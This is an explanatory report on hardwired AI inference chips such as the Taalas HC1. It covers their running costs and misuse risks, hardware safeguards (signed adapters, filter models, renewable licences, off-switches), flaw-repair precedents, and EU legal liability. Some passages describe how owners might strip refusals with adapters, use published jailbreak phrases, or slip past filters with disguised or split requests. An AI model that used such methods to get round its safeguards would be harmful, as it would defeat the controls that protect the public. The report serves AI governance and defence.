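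On a small scale, owning a GPU is easier to explain than owning a hardwired chip. Millions of people own GPUs for games or work, whereas someone with an HC1 has bought an unusual product from a single maker. A GPU owner can also delete the model file, while a hardwired chip remains evidence of which model its owner had. This comparison rests on reasoning alone, since nobody appears to have studied how well either would escape notice.

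### What a million tokens cost

The energy a chip uses per token is its power divided by its speed:

energy per token = 200 watts ÷ 17,000 tokens per second ≈ 0.012 joules

That is 12 millijoules per token, or about 3.3 watt-hours per million tokens, for the card without its host computer. The table compares this with Verma's measurements of the H100, which also leave out the host. The last column is based on an assumed electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

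| Hardware | Requests at once | Joules per token | Watt-hours per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, from Taalas's figures | 1 | 0.012 | 3.3 | $0.0005 |
| H100, measured | 1 | 4.03 | 1,119 | $0.17 |
| H100, measured | 16 | 0.29 | 81 | $0.012 |
| H100, measured | 64 | 0.091 | 25 | $0.004 |

The HC1 uses about 340 times less energy than a GPU serving one user, but only about 8 times less than a GPU handling 64 requests. A GPU can probably use even less energy per token. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) tested batches of 32 to 1,024 requests on six families of models and found that energy per token at first fell as the batches grew. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on a B200 with 512 requests at once. It used 0.151 joules per token, half of what Verma measured for the same model on an H100 with 64 requests.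 If the energy used by Llama 3.1 8B also halved, the HC1's advantage would shrink to about 4 times.

The HC1 may also do better than the table suggests. Taalas reports the chip's speed for one user, not its total speed when a card serves several. If different layers of the chip can work on different users' tokens at the same time, the total could be higher and the energy per token lower.

For a GPU serving many requests, the purchase price is a bigger expense than electricity. Supermicro's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen 5.0 x16 Graphics Card (GPU-NVH100-80)* page listed an original price of $27,295. Spread over three years of constant use at 3,200 tokens per second, that adds about 9 cents per million tokens, more than 20 times the cost of the electricity. A much cheaper graphics card can also run an 8-billion-weight model, but more slowly.

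Taalas has not published a price for the HC1 card. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the cost of using it at about $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with $0.10 at Cerebras. At the HC1 rate, running a card nonstop would cost about $4,000 a year.

A million messages of 300 tokens each would therefore cost about $28 on the H100, including a share of its purchase price, and a little over $2 on the HC1. The H100 would need 26 hours and the HC1 about five. Saving $26 is unlikely to determine whether anyone runs a fraud or a propaganda campaign. It matters more to someone who wants to generate text continuously for months.

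Larger hardwired models could also be cheap to run. Liu and colleagues simulated a system for GPT-oss 120B that would use about 7.7 watt-hours per million tokens. The Weekly Kaitchup reports a simulated cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens and a speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 split across many Taalas chips.

### Mass persuasion and fraud

*AI baked into silicon* presents disinformation as a more worrying use of small hardwired models than weapons. It describes a scenario in which someone buys a few thousand cheap devices, gets past their safeguards and uses them as a portable data centre for propaganda. The essay offers no data for this scenario, and such devices are not yet on sale. If the HC1's stated speed is accurate, thousands of chips would also be unnecessary, because one card could write nearly five million 300-token messages a day.

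Getting people to read the messages would be harder than generating them. Someone running a campaign also needs accounts that look genuine, working phone numbers or email addresses, and ways around the platforms' spam detection, none of which a faster chip provides.

There is better evidence that a small model can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain moved when they discussed political issues with 19 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade could matter more than making it larger. In one technique, the model wrote several replies at each turn and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. With tuning of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B, the model on the HC1, became about as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

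A fast chip is well suited to writing several replies so that one can be picked. An HC1 could write twelve replies of 300 tokens in about a fifth of a second, while a GPU writing all twelve at once would take a few seconds. The other person would hardly notice the difference in a text chat, but in a phone call with a synthetic voice, a pause of several seconds before every reply might give the caller away. The scammer would still need fast speech software, as well as hardware to run the second model.

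The HC1 is less suited to holding many conversations at once because its rewritable memory is small. A scammer with hundreds of victims would have to move each conversation in and out of the chip, or have the chip reprocess it from the beginning for every reply. The speed advantage should therefore be greatest for short, unconnected messages such as phishing emails.

Fraudsters don't need a special chip to write phishing emails. In 2025, Reuters reporters sent emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. The test didn't include a model as small as the HC1's, which might do worse. But a fraudster who can send thousands of messages can make money with a much lower success rate.

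A hardwired model close to the most capable available would probably help a fraudster most in long deceptions, where the model has to keep a story consistent for weeks. The British experiments suggest a smaller gain for political persuasion, because tuning a smaller model can make up for much of the difference in size.

### Cyber attack

An attacker can try the same problem many times and needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. At 2,000 tokens per attempt, those tries would take the HC1 about two minutes and the H100, working on 64 attempts at once, about ten and a half minutes. If the success rate were one in a million, a million attempts would take the HC1 33 hours and the H100 just over a week. The HC1's speed doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding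 the answer.

Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how far extra computing improves an open-weight model's results on hacking exercises. They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, four times as many as fit on an HC1. With eight hours of H100 time, they raised its score by more than 40% over its starting score. Their methods included repeated attempts and better prompts, which would work on a hardwired chip, and retraining, which would not work on the chip's base weights.

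Repeated attempts work well in exercises because software can check immediately whether the model has succeeded. They also work well for finding weaknesses in a downloaded copy of a program, since the attacker can test each idea in private. They are less suited to attacking a live system, because failed attempts may alert the defenders and the attacker has to wait for the target's computers to respond, however fast the chip is. An attack may also involve reading long files and logs, which would soon fill the HC1's rewritable memory.

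The added risk would be greater with a frontier-class model, because the model could plan an attack with many steps and the chip would let it work through them quickly. Models that reason before answering write a lot of text. Chung and colleagues found an average of 6,988 tokens per answer on problem-solving tasks, compared with 717 in ordinary conversation. If an attack took 100 problem-solving answers of average length, the model would write them in about a minute at the speed simulated for DeepSeek R1, compared with nearly two hours at 100 tokens per second. The target's response times would add to both, but defenders could have much less time to notice and react.

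How dangerous this would be depends on the model. Before releasing GPT-oss 120B, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as good as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. The result covers one large model from August 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones.

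### Biological and chemical weapons

A hardwired chip's speed helps least with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs correct instructions, materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A chip that writes a thousand plans in a minute is of little use to someone who can't tell which would work. In hacking, software can often test an answer in seconds, but testing a biological method can take weeks in a laboratory. The same reasoning applies to chemical weapons.

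Small models may still know something about biological weapons. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Deep Ignorance, a research project that trained models with 6.9 billion weights, slightly fewer than the HC1's. The researchers removed material related to biological weapons from some models' training data. These filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of biological risk knowledge. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant documents raised their scores, but they stayed well below the unfiltered models.

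A model of this size can learn dangerous facts if its training data contains them. A test score doesn't show that the model could guide someone through making a weapon, and *AI baked into silicon* says cheap chips are unlikely to be able to do this. This is plausible, but the essay gives no test results to support it.

The filtering experiments also suggest a way to make a hardwired model safer. Unlike refusal training, filtering can stop a model from learning dangerous material. If the manufacturer hardwires a filtered model, the owner can't retrain its base weights to put the knowledge back, though an adapter might restore some of it. The owner could also include dangerous documents in a prompt, and the filtered models in the experiments were able to use information supplied this way. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood a combination of such prompts and further training.

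Frontier-class models are a greater concern because they can explain methods and help find mistakes. But if the model is open-weight, most of that help is already available on rented GPUs, and a chip would only provide it faster. Wallace and colleagues concluded that GPT-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, without substantially advancing them.

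If a developer sold its best closed model on chips that customers could run offline, those customers would gain access to capabilities previously available only through a monitored service. The chip would then add to the risk even if it were no faster than a GPU and nobody could copy the weights out of it.

### Arguments that the risk is limited

*AI baked into silicon* argues that physical chips limit misuse because people can't copy them. This follows from how the chips work, so it needs no experiment. Having to get a chip limits how many people can run the model at the chip's speed, but if the model is open-weight, anyone without a chip can still run it from the weights file.

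The number of chips could still be large if single orders reach the millions, as The Next Platform considers possible. Someone planning misuse could buy chips in bulk, directly or through a company set up for the purpose, or buy used ones. When the owner of an HC1 wants a newer model, selling the old card may be the only way to recover any money, so used cards could become cheap just as their makers lose interest in them. This is a prediction, because no second-hand market for hardwired chips appears to exist yet.

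A criminal group would find it much harder than a government to have its own large model hardwired. A government could afford the $184 million that Liu and colleagues estimate for their GPT-oss system, but most criminals would have to buy, rent or steal a finished system.

*AI baked into silicon* also argues that the cheapest chips would spread most widely but hold the weakest models. The HC1 supports this, since it is a large chip that holds only a small model. But the persuasion experiments show that a weak model is enough for some kinds of misuse. Small models are also improving, if Exstill is right that one with 1.7 billion weights can now match the HC1's compressed Llama at predicting text. The essay itself predicts that models trained with three-valued weights will narrow the gap between what fits on a chip and what is useful.

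A fixed model also falls behind newer ones. The essay says developers release new frontier models about every six months, and the Llama on the HC1 was 19 months old at launch. Age matters most in cyberattacks, because an old model won't have information about recently discovered weaknesses unless the user supplies it. It matters less in fraud, because a model that can write a convincing fake message from a bank today will probably still be able to in five years, although spam filters may have improved.

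The delay could also be much shorter than 19 months. According to the forum explainer, open-weight models are on average about three months behind the best closed ones. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a model into a chip, so the minimum delay would be about five months, plus any time for testing, delivery or a new base design.

That short gap means a hardwired chip could hold a very capable model, but also that someone planning misuse could download an equally capable one without the chip. For open-weight models, the added risk therefore comes mainly from the chip's speed and lower running costs. These matter most for automated cyber attacks and live conversations, and least for biological and chemical weapons.

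Coverage of Taalas by The Next Platform, CNX Software and *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* mentions no misuse of an HC1. This is weak evidence that the chip is safe, because Taalas introduced it through a hosted service, so few people have been able to run one privately, and because a scam message written on an HC1 would look the same as one written on a GPU.

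## Building in controls and repairing a flaw after sale

A company selling hardwired chips must choose the controls before it orders the chips, because any control that can withstand a determined owner needs circuits on or beside the chip. On the HC1, only two metal layers change from one model to the next, but a circuit that checks signatures also needs transistors underneath. Adding such a circuit to a design that lacks it would probably mean revising the base that every later model shares.

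Most published ideas for such controls are for general-purpose AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a small security processor that enforces agreed rules. Many of the suggested rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run, are pointless on a chip that can't train a model, but the methods for checking updates, limiting use and blocking output could carry over. Taalas does not appear to have announced any of these controls for the HC1.

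### Adapters signed by the maker

A chip can reject any adapter that its maker has not approved. The maker creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the factory puts in the chip's ROM. After testing an adapter, the maker uses the private key to calculate a signature for that exact file. When the host loads the adapter into SRAM, the chip uses the public key to check the signature against the file, and ignores the adapter if they don't match. The chip has to check the copy in SRAM and then lock it, or the owner could swap in another adapter after the check.

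*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that personal computers already check signatures in a similar way with Secure Boot. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) estimates that a block containing a compact signature checker needs about 40,000 transistors, less than a millionth of the number on the HC1.

A signature doesn't show whether an adapter is out of date. If the maker signs an adapter in March and finds a fault in it in June, the owner could keep loading the March version. O’Gara and colleagues suggest numbering chip licences and having the chip reject any number lower than the highest it has accepted. The same method would work for adapters, but the chip would need a little memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't reset.

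An owner could also run the chip without an adapter, since SRAM is empty at start-up. If the adapter contains a safety fix, the chip must be designed not to run without it. That design would let the maker force any adapter on the owner, including one that makes the model worse.

Signing stops an owner from loading a downloaded adapter that removes the model's refusals. It doesn't prevent jailbreaks. It also fails if someone steals the private key, because every chip with the matching public key will accept whatever the thief signs. The maker can also approve a customer's adapter that weakens refusals in a way its tests missed.

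The owner can no longer customise the model without permission. A hospital that trained an adapter on patients' letters would have to send it to the maker for approval, and an adapter can reveal something about the text it was trained on. Requiring approval still seems a reasonable default for any chip that supports adapters, because the circuit costs almost nothing and the chip can work offline.

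### A separate filter model

A maker can also pair the hardwired chip with a second model that filters the user's requests and the chip's answers. The filter runs on ordinary rewritable hardware, so the maker can retrain it whenever people find a way past it. In a data centre, it could run on the Instinct GPUs that AMD plans to combine with the Taalas technology.

The filter has to read tokens as fast as the chip writes them. A model does roughly two calculations per weight for each token, so a filter with a billion weights would need about 34 trillion calculations per second to read 17,000 tokens per second. That is close to the rated maximum of the AI processors in recent laptops, but easy for a data-centre GPU. Reading tokens is also easier to speed up than writing them.

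A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, points out that usually only whoever controls the server can screen text. On a card in a customer's computer, the filter works only if text can't reach the chip any other way. FlexHEG would ensure this, because everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through its security processor, which sits inside the sealed enclosure. The HC1 would be easier to enclose than a GPU in that it has no separate memory chips, but the enclosure would still have to let out 200 watts of heat.

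Whoever can sign updates for the security processor controls the filter. Petrie and colleagues would require several members of a group to sign each update before it takes effect, for example five of seven. They also suggest blocking the chip if its owner goes too long without installing an update, perhaps three months. To keep the group from imposing ever stricter rules, they would let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules that everyone accepted at the start. Applied to a filter, however, this option would let an owner go back to the original version and lose every later fix.

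A filter can block a newly discovered attack within days, without any change to the main model. But it misses disguised requests and harmful tasks split into parts that look harmless, and it also blocks some legitimate text. The owner's privacy can be well protected, because a local filter can work without reporting the text it checks, and the FlexHEG design rules out sending anything without the owner's knowledge. But the owner's device still blocks certain text under rules that other people can change.

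The extra hardware could cost too much for cheap products. Petrie and colleagues describe a prototype that costs less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and doesn't meet all their security requirements.

### A licence that has to be renewed

Another option is a chip that stops working unless someone keeps authorising it. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip generates a random number and the owner sends it to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key and sends the licence back. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which falls with each operation. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. Each licence works only once because the chip generates a new random number every time.

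Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. The seller could also be the authoriser. O'Gara and colleagues give a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor they already have.

Metering should be easier on a hardwired chip than on a GPU. A GPU's operation count doesn't show whether the owner is training a model, running one or simulating the weather. An HC1 only ever runs one model, so its allowance could simply be a number of tokens. A licence might allow 10 million tokens a day, which the chip could generate in about ten minutes. Few households would ever need more, but someone who wanted a million messages of 300 tokens each would have to wait 30 days instead of five hours. The allowance would give an offline chip a rate limit to replace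 the one it loses by running outside the provider's data centre.

A licence can slow down a spam campaign or disable a stolen card, but it can't stop an owner from getting one dangerous answer, because it doesn't depend on what the chip writes. It also makes the owner dependent on the authoriser. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, no chip could renew its licence. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and issuing licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips at once. A thief who copied the key could authorise any number of chips, so Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches. On a chip like the HC1, the matching public key could perhaps go in the metal layers that already change with each model.

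The design suits servers better than small devices. Petrie's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so a hearing aid switched off at night would need a new licence every morning. The chip could store the allowance permanently instead, but then an attacker could try to tamper with it.

The owner also gives up some privacy, though less than with a hosted model. The authoriser learns that a chip is in use and roughly how much it is used, but not what anyone writes with it. The loss of independence is greater. Hardwired chips are attractive partly because they work without a connection or a supplier, and a factory that bought them for that reason would not want a machine to stop because a company had changed owners, as Taalas has.

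### An off-switch

The design switches chips off by withholding their next licence rather than by sending a remote shutdown command. Petrie rejects remote commands because nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown place with no connection, and the owner could shield the chip from the signal.

The harder part is stopping the owner from bypassing the check. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of separate security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small but necessary function, such as an addition or the routing of data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an Nvidia H100 and 0.75% of those on an HC1. Petrie aims to protect groups of 10,000 or more chips against a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion. A fraudster might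 need only one chip, but would have far less money.

Petrie's design exists only on paper. Its method of checking licences would be as permanent as the weights, so the chip's maker couldn't replace it later, and future quantum computers might be able to forge some kinds of signature. A chip that will stay in use for many years should therefore include several kinds of security block, as Petrie recommends.

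Some designs would also disable a chip when someone tampers with it. FlexHEG would erase any secrets in the enclosure and blow microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never worked again. This protects weights stored in ordinary memory, but it can't erase weights that are part of the metal wiring, which a thief could still photograph. O’Gara and colleagues mention more violent methods, including a thin layer of reactive particles that would burn through the metal layers. That might destroy the weights, but it seems unsuitable for a hearing aid. False alarms would be expensive too. If each of 10,000 cards had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the operator would lose about one card a day.

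An off-switch in the chip makes more sense for a closed model than for an open-weight one. If a chip with an open-weight model is switched off, its user can still run the model on other hardware and loses only the chip's speed and low running cost.

### Keeping the chips in data centres

The simplest control is not to sell the chips. The provider keeps them in its own building and sends customers only text, so it can use all the external safeguards it would use with a GPU. This requires no special circuits or cryptographic keys. Petrie calls direct physical control the most straightforward method of governance, but warns that commercial and strategic pressures often put powerful chips in places with little oversight.

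This control fails if the provider is careless, if someone steals the cards, or if the provider sells them when it buys newer ones. It also gives customers the least privacy, because their text passes through someone else's computers. A commenter on the forum post describes a partial remedy, a service that runs open-weight models in a sealed part of a GPU so that even the company hosting them can't read the conversations. But then the provider can't check the conversations for patterns of misuse either, and would have to rely on a filter inside the sealed part.

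Developers should choose this option if they are considering hardwiring a closed model that could seriously help with weapons or cyber attacks. The other controls rely on the assumption that an attacker who has the chip in a lab will fail, and no published test on a hardwired chip supports that assumption.

### Knowing the base model without inspection

The forum post mainly proposes that GPUs should run only models that have a safety certificate. It compares this to the certificates websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. The post concedes that nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, and suggests certifying something easier, that the file is the developer's original with no safeguards removed.

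Even this would be difficult on a GPU. Researchers and hobbyists often alter models for harmless reasons, so the author would apply the rule only to very capable models. The author would put the check in Nvidia's own software, but Nvidia has little reason to restrict what its customers can run. A commenter would prefer to build the check into the hardware, and cites an expert who thinks Nvidia's version of the necessary technology has probably had little testing.

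A hardwired chip already does most of what the proposal asks for. It can't load an altered base model, so anyone who knows which chip a device contains also knows which base weights it runs, and no inspector has to search the owner's files. The chip would need to check only adapters. Hobbyists could still experiment on GPUs.

The buyer has to trust that the factory used the right weights. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing the circuits to look for unauthorised changes. Knowing which model is on a chip is useful only if that model was good enough. If the model complies with dangerous requests, the certificate would confirm only that the chip contains the certified model.

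### Responding to a flaw found after sale

Suppose six months after a chip goes on sale, a researcher publishes a short phrase that makes the chip's model comply with most harmful requests. The phrase works on every chip with those weights.

The fastest response is a host filter. An engineer can block the phrase within hours and obvious variations within a few days. Attackers will look for new wording, so the filter gains time without removing the flaw.

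A signed adapter may do better, because it changes how the model responds. Engineers can train it on GPUs using an exact copy of the chip's compressed weights, but they have to test it as thoroughly as any other adapter, so even a quick repair would take a few weeks.

If neither works well enough, the operator can restrict what the chip does. A provider might use it only to summarise documents for known customers and send everything else to GPUs. The provider could do this on the first day, while the adapter is still being trained. An authoriser could issue smaller licences to chips that need them. Without a licence system, the maker of an offline device can only publish advice.

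A recall takes longer because the maker has to find the owners, persuade them to respond and collect the devices. The maker also has to give the owners something in return, since the chip can't run another model.

Removing the flaw from the base weights requires a new chip, and the two-month turnaround Bajic advertises covers only part of that work.

The timeline below is for a hypothetical provider with 10,000 cards in 1,000 servers. The two months come from Taalas, and the other times are assumptions. If a technician needs half an hour to replace the ten cards in a server, five technicians working eight-hour days can replace all the cards in about 13 days.

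| Step | Time | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 1 week | 7 |
| Retrain, compress and retest the model | 5 weeks | 42 |
| Turn the new weights into working cards | 2 months | 103 |
| Test the first cards | 10 days | 113 |
| Replace all 10,000 cards | 13 days | 126 |

The estimate of about four months for the full repair is optimistic, because it assumes that the first attempt at retraining works and that 10,000 cards arrive as quickly as the first few. If the two months cover only the work up to tape-out, as SiliconANGLE's account implies, manufacturing would add three more months, for a total of about seven. A model spread over many chips could also need a new version of each one. During the repair, the provider would depend on its filter, its adapter and any restrictions on use.

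### The Pentium division error

Intel went through a repair like this in 1994, with a fault in a table built into its Pentium processor. To divide quickly, the Pentium looked up each step of the answer in this table, which had 2,048 entries. The presence or absence of transistors in a grid set the table's contents, so software could not change them. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), five entries held 0 when they should have held 2, which occasionally made a division slightly wrong.

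Intel found the Pentium's division fault in its own tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design. It considered the problem trivial because only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong. In October, a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed that his computer gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. That division failed on three Pentium computers. Once the number was public, anyone with an affected chip could produce the error at will. Similarly, a published jailbreak lets anyone reproduce a failure in a model that almost always refuses harmful requests.

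Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. The complaints spread from online forums to national television, and on 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. On 20 December, Intel (1994) announced that it would replace the processor for any concerned owner. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Offer Replacements for Flawed Chip* reported that Andrew Grove, Intel's chief executive, apologised for questioning people who had asked for a replacement.

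Intel's 1994 annual report records a $475 million pre-tax charge for replacing and writing off the chips. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the figure was a deliberately high estimate and included unsold stock. Intel's profit for the quarter fell to $372 million from $594 million a year earlier.

Making the new chips was a small part of the expense. In the Los Angeles Times' *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*, one analyst put the cost of a replacement at up to $200, while the chip cost about $30 to make. Shipping, labour and customer service presumably accounted for most of the difference. The silicon could also be the cheapest part of replacing hardwired chips in consumer products.

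The same analyst expected businesses to ask for replacements for all 3 million of their Pentiums, but only 1 million of the 5 million consumers to ask for one. If that forecast was right, 4 million faulty chips stayed in use until their owners threw the computers away. There seems to be no public count of how many remained, though the Los Angeles Times (1997) later confirmed that Intel had replaced millions.

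Those owners did have a software remedy. Cleve Moler of MathWorks, which makes the mathematical program MATLAB, and other engineers wrote code that checked each divisor before the chip used it. If the divisor was in a risky range, the code multiplied both numbers in the division by 15/16, which avoided the faulty entries without changing the answer. A host filter that rewrites dangerous prompts is much like this code, but it is likely to work less well, because engineers could identify exactly which divisors were risky, whereas nobody can list every prompt that gets past a model's refusals.

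### The iPhone boot ROM fault

In September 2019, a security researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way to exploit a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones. The boot ROM contains the first instructions a phone runs, including those that check Apple's signature on the software that loads next. Apple can't rewrite the boot ROM after manufacture. The flaw affected every iPhone from the 4S, released in 2011, to the X, released in 2017, as well as many iPads.

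Apple did not replace the phones. The risk to most owners was limited, because an attacker had to have the phone in hand and the effect ended when the phone restarted. Apple's newer chips, starting with the one introduced in 2018, did not have the fault, but the company kept selling the affected iPhone 8 until April 2020. That year, it also updated the separate security processor in some affected models to protect the owner's data better. Apple could limit the damage because part of the phone's security was still rewritable.

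Apple therefore avoided anything like Intel's bill, and the faulty hardware stayed in use for much longer. The last affected iPhones could run Apple's newest operating system until September 2023. One affected iPad, which went on sale the month axi0mX published the fault, could do so until September 2025, and many of these devices still work.

If the circuit that checks adapters' signatures has a fault, the maker can't repair it, and owners may be able to load whatever they like for as long as the chip lasts. A designer should keep that circuit as simple as possible. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend formally verifying the parts that security depends on most, which means proving mathematically that they behave as intended.

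### Offline consumer devices

Now suppose a manufacturer has sold a million small devices that contain the flawed model and rarely or never connect to a network. Engineers can prepare the new chip as quickly as before, so the first chips could pass their tests on day 113. Building devices with them and shipping those devices to shops might take another month. The manufacturer could begin exchanging devices on about day 143, when all one million might still contain the old model.

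A filter or signed adapter would have been ready much earlier, but each owner has to hear about it and install it. Some devices may not be able to accept one. People who want to misuse the model will keep the old device anyway.

If one in five owners asks for a replacement, as the analyst expected of Pentium owners, 800,000 faulty devices will remain. If owners then throw away 15% of the remaining devices each year, about 355,000 will still be in use after five years. Both rates are guesses. More owners would ask for replacements if the flaw were more frightening, and probably fewer would if the product were cheap and they had never registered it.

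With renewable licences, the manufacturer could have stopped every device within days or weeks, provided nobody had bypassed the licence check. It would also have stopped the devices of people who used them harmlessly every day and had no replacement yet. That might be acceptable for a toy, but a hearing aid or blood pressure monitor should keep performing its basic functions when the language model stops, and the manufacturer has to design it to do so before selling the first one.

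## Who is legally responsible for a model that cannot be updated

When someone finds a flaw in a hardwired model, the companies that sold the device, made the chip, and trained the model may each be responsible. A hypothetical case is the easiest way to see how the law divides responsibility among them.

A chip maker downloads Llama 3.1 8B, compresses it and hardwires it into a chip. A device maker builds the chip into a home assistant that reads out manuals and product labels and answers questions about them. The assistant works offline, and owners load manuals from a USB stick. It goes on sale in the EU and the United States in March 2027. A year later, a researcher finds that certain wording in a manual makes the assistant leave out safety warnings. By then, one owner has damaged her lungs by mixing two cleaning products after the assistant told her she could.

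No regulator or court appears to have dealt with a hardwired model. The dates in the table are settled law, but applying the laws to such a chip often takes interpretation.

| Law | When it applies | Whom it mainly affects in this case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, or from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Meta |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the use | Nobody, unless the device has a high-risk use |
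| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027 | Device maker and chip maker |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Device maker and chip maker |
| California's frontier-model law | Since 1 January 2026 | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Nobody |

### Whether the chip maker becomes the model's provider

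The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company can be a provider without running a service.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

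6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³

The model is therefore general-purpose, but its training compute is far below the 10²⁵ floating-point operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, exceeds that threshold at about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Hardwiring a model probably doesn't take it outside the Act. The guidelines list a "physical copy" among the ways to place a model on the market. They don't mention chips, but a chip containing all the weights seems to count as one. However, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, which Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. The chip maker is selling new copies of that existing model, so it becomes a provider only if its changes produce what the Commission regards as a new model.

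The Commission's indicative test is whether the changes used more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ calculations, which would take an H100 GPU more than seven years at its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Quantisation uses a tiny fraction of this, even with some retraining. Chen and colleagues repaired the refusals of a compressed Llama 2 in about an hour of GPU time. Under the guidelines, Meta therefore remains the provider and the chip maker does not become one.

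The result is less certain for a more powerful model. The computing threshold is only a way of estimating whether a change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a chip maker destroyed a systemic-risk model's refusals by compressing it, the risk could rise sharply even though the compression took very little computing. The guidelines don't cover this case, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

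A company can also become the provider without changing the model. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, the Commission considers the model's provider to be whoever builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU. Meta's terms for the Llama 3.2 models that accept images as well as text do not license them to companies based in the EU, but let people there use products that contain them. Whether this is a clear exclusion is debatable, so a device maker should settle the question before ordering chips.

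### What the device maker is entitled to know

The EU AI Act requires a model's provider to give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the tasks the model is meant for, its training data and what a company needs to integrate it. The Act exempts some open-source models, but the Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires this above 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's interpretation Meta can't use the exemption for that model.

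The device maker may still have to design the assistant without this information. Because Llama 3.1 was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is five months after the assistant goes on sale.

Even complete documentation from Meta would describe the original model, not the compressed one in the chip. The chip maker knows how compression changed the model's refusals, but because it is not the model's provider, these rules don't require it to tell anyone. The device maker should therefore buy the chips only if the chip maker shares its test results for the final weights.

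Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act places extra responsibilities on companies that supply components for high-risk AI systems, including a written agreement on the information and technical access the system's provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines. Hardwiring is an example, because the chip maker changes the model without becoming its provider.

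A home assistant that reads manuals is probably not high-risk, but the same chip could be part of a high-risk system if it screened job applicants or performed a safety function in a medical device. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a manufacturer that builds AI into a regulated product as a safety component becomes the provider of the high-risk system, so it can't leave that role to the chipmaker.

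Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved many high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market at their deadline unless their design later changes significantly. Since a hardwired model can't change, a device on the market before its deadline could keep this exemption for as long as it works.

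### What an order to withdraw the model could achieve

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these the most extreme measures and notes that the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider first.

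In this case, the request would go to Meta. Meta could stop offering the model for download, but it has no list of the assistant's owners and no way to reach their chips. It's also unclear what recalling a model means in law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for models.

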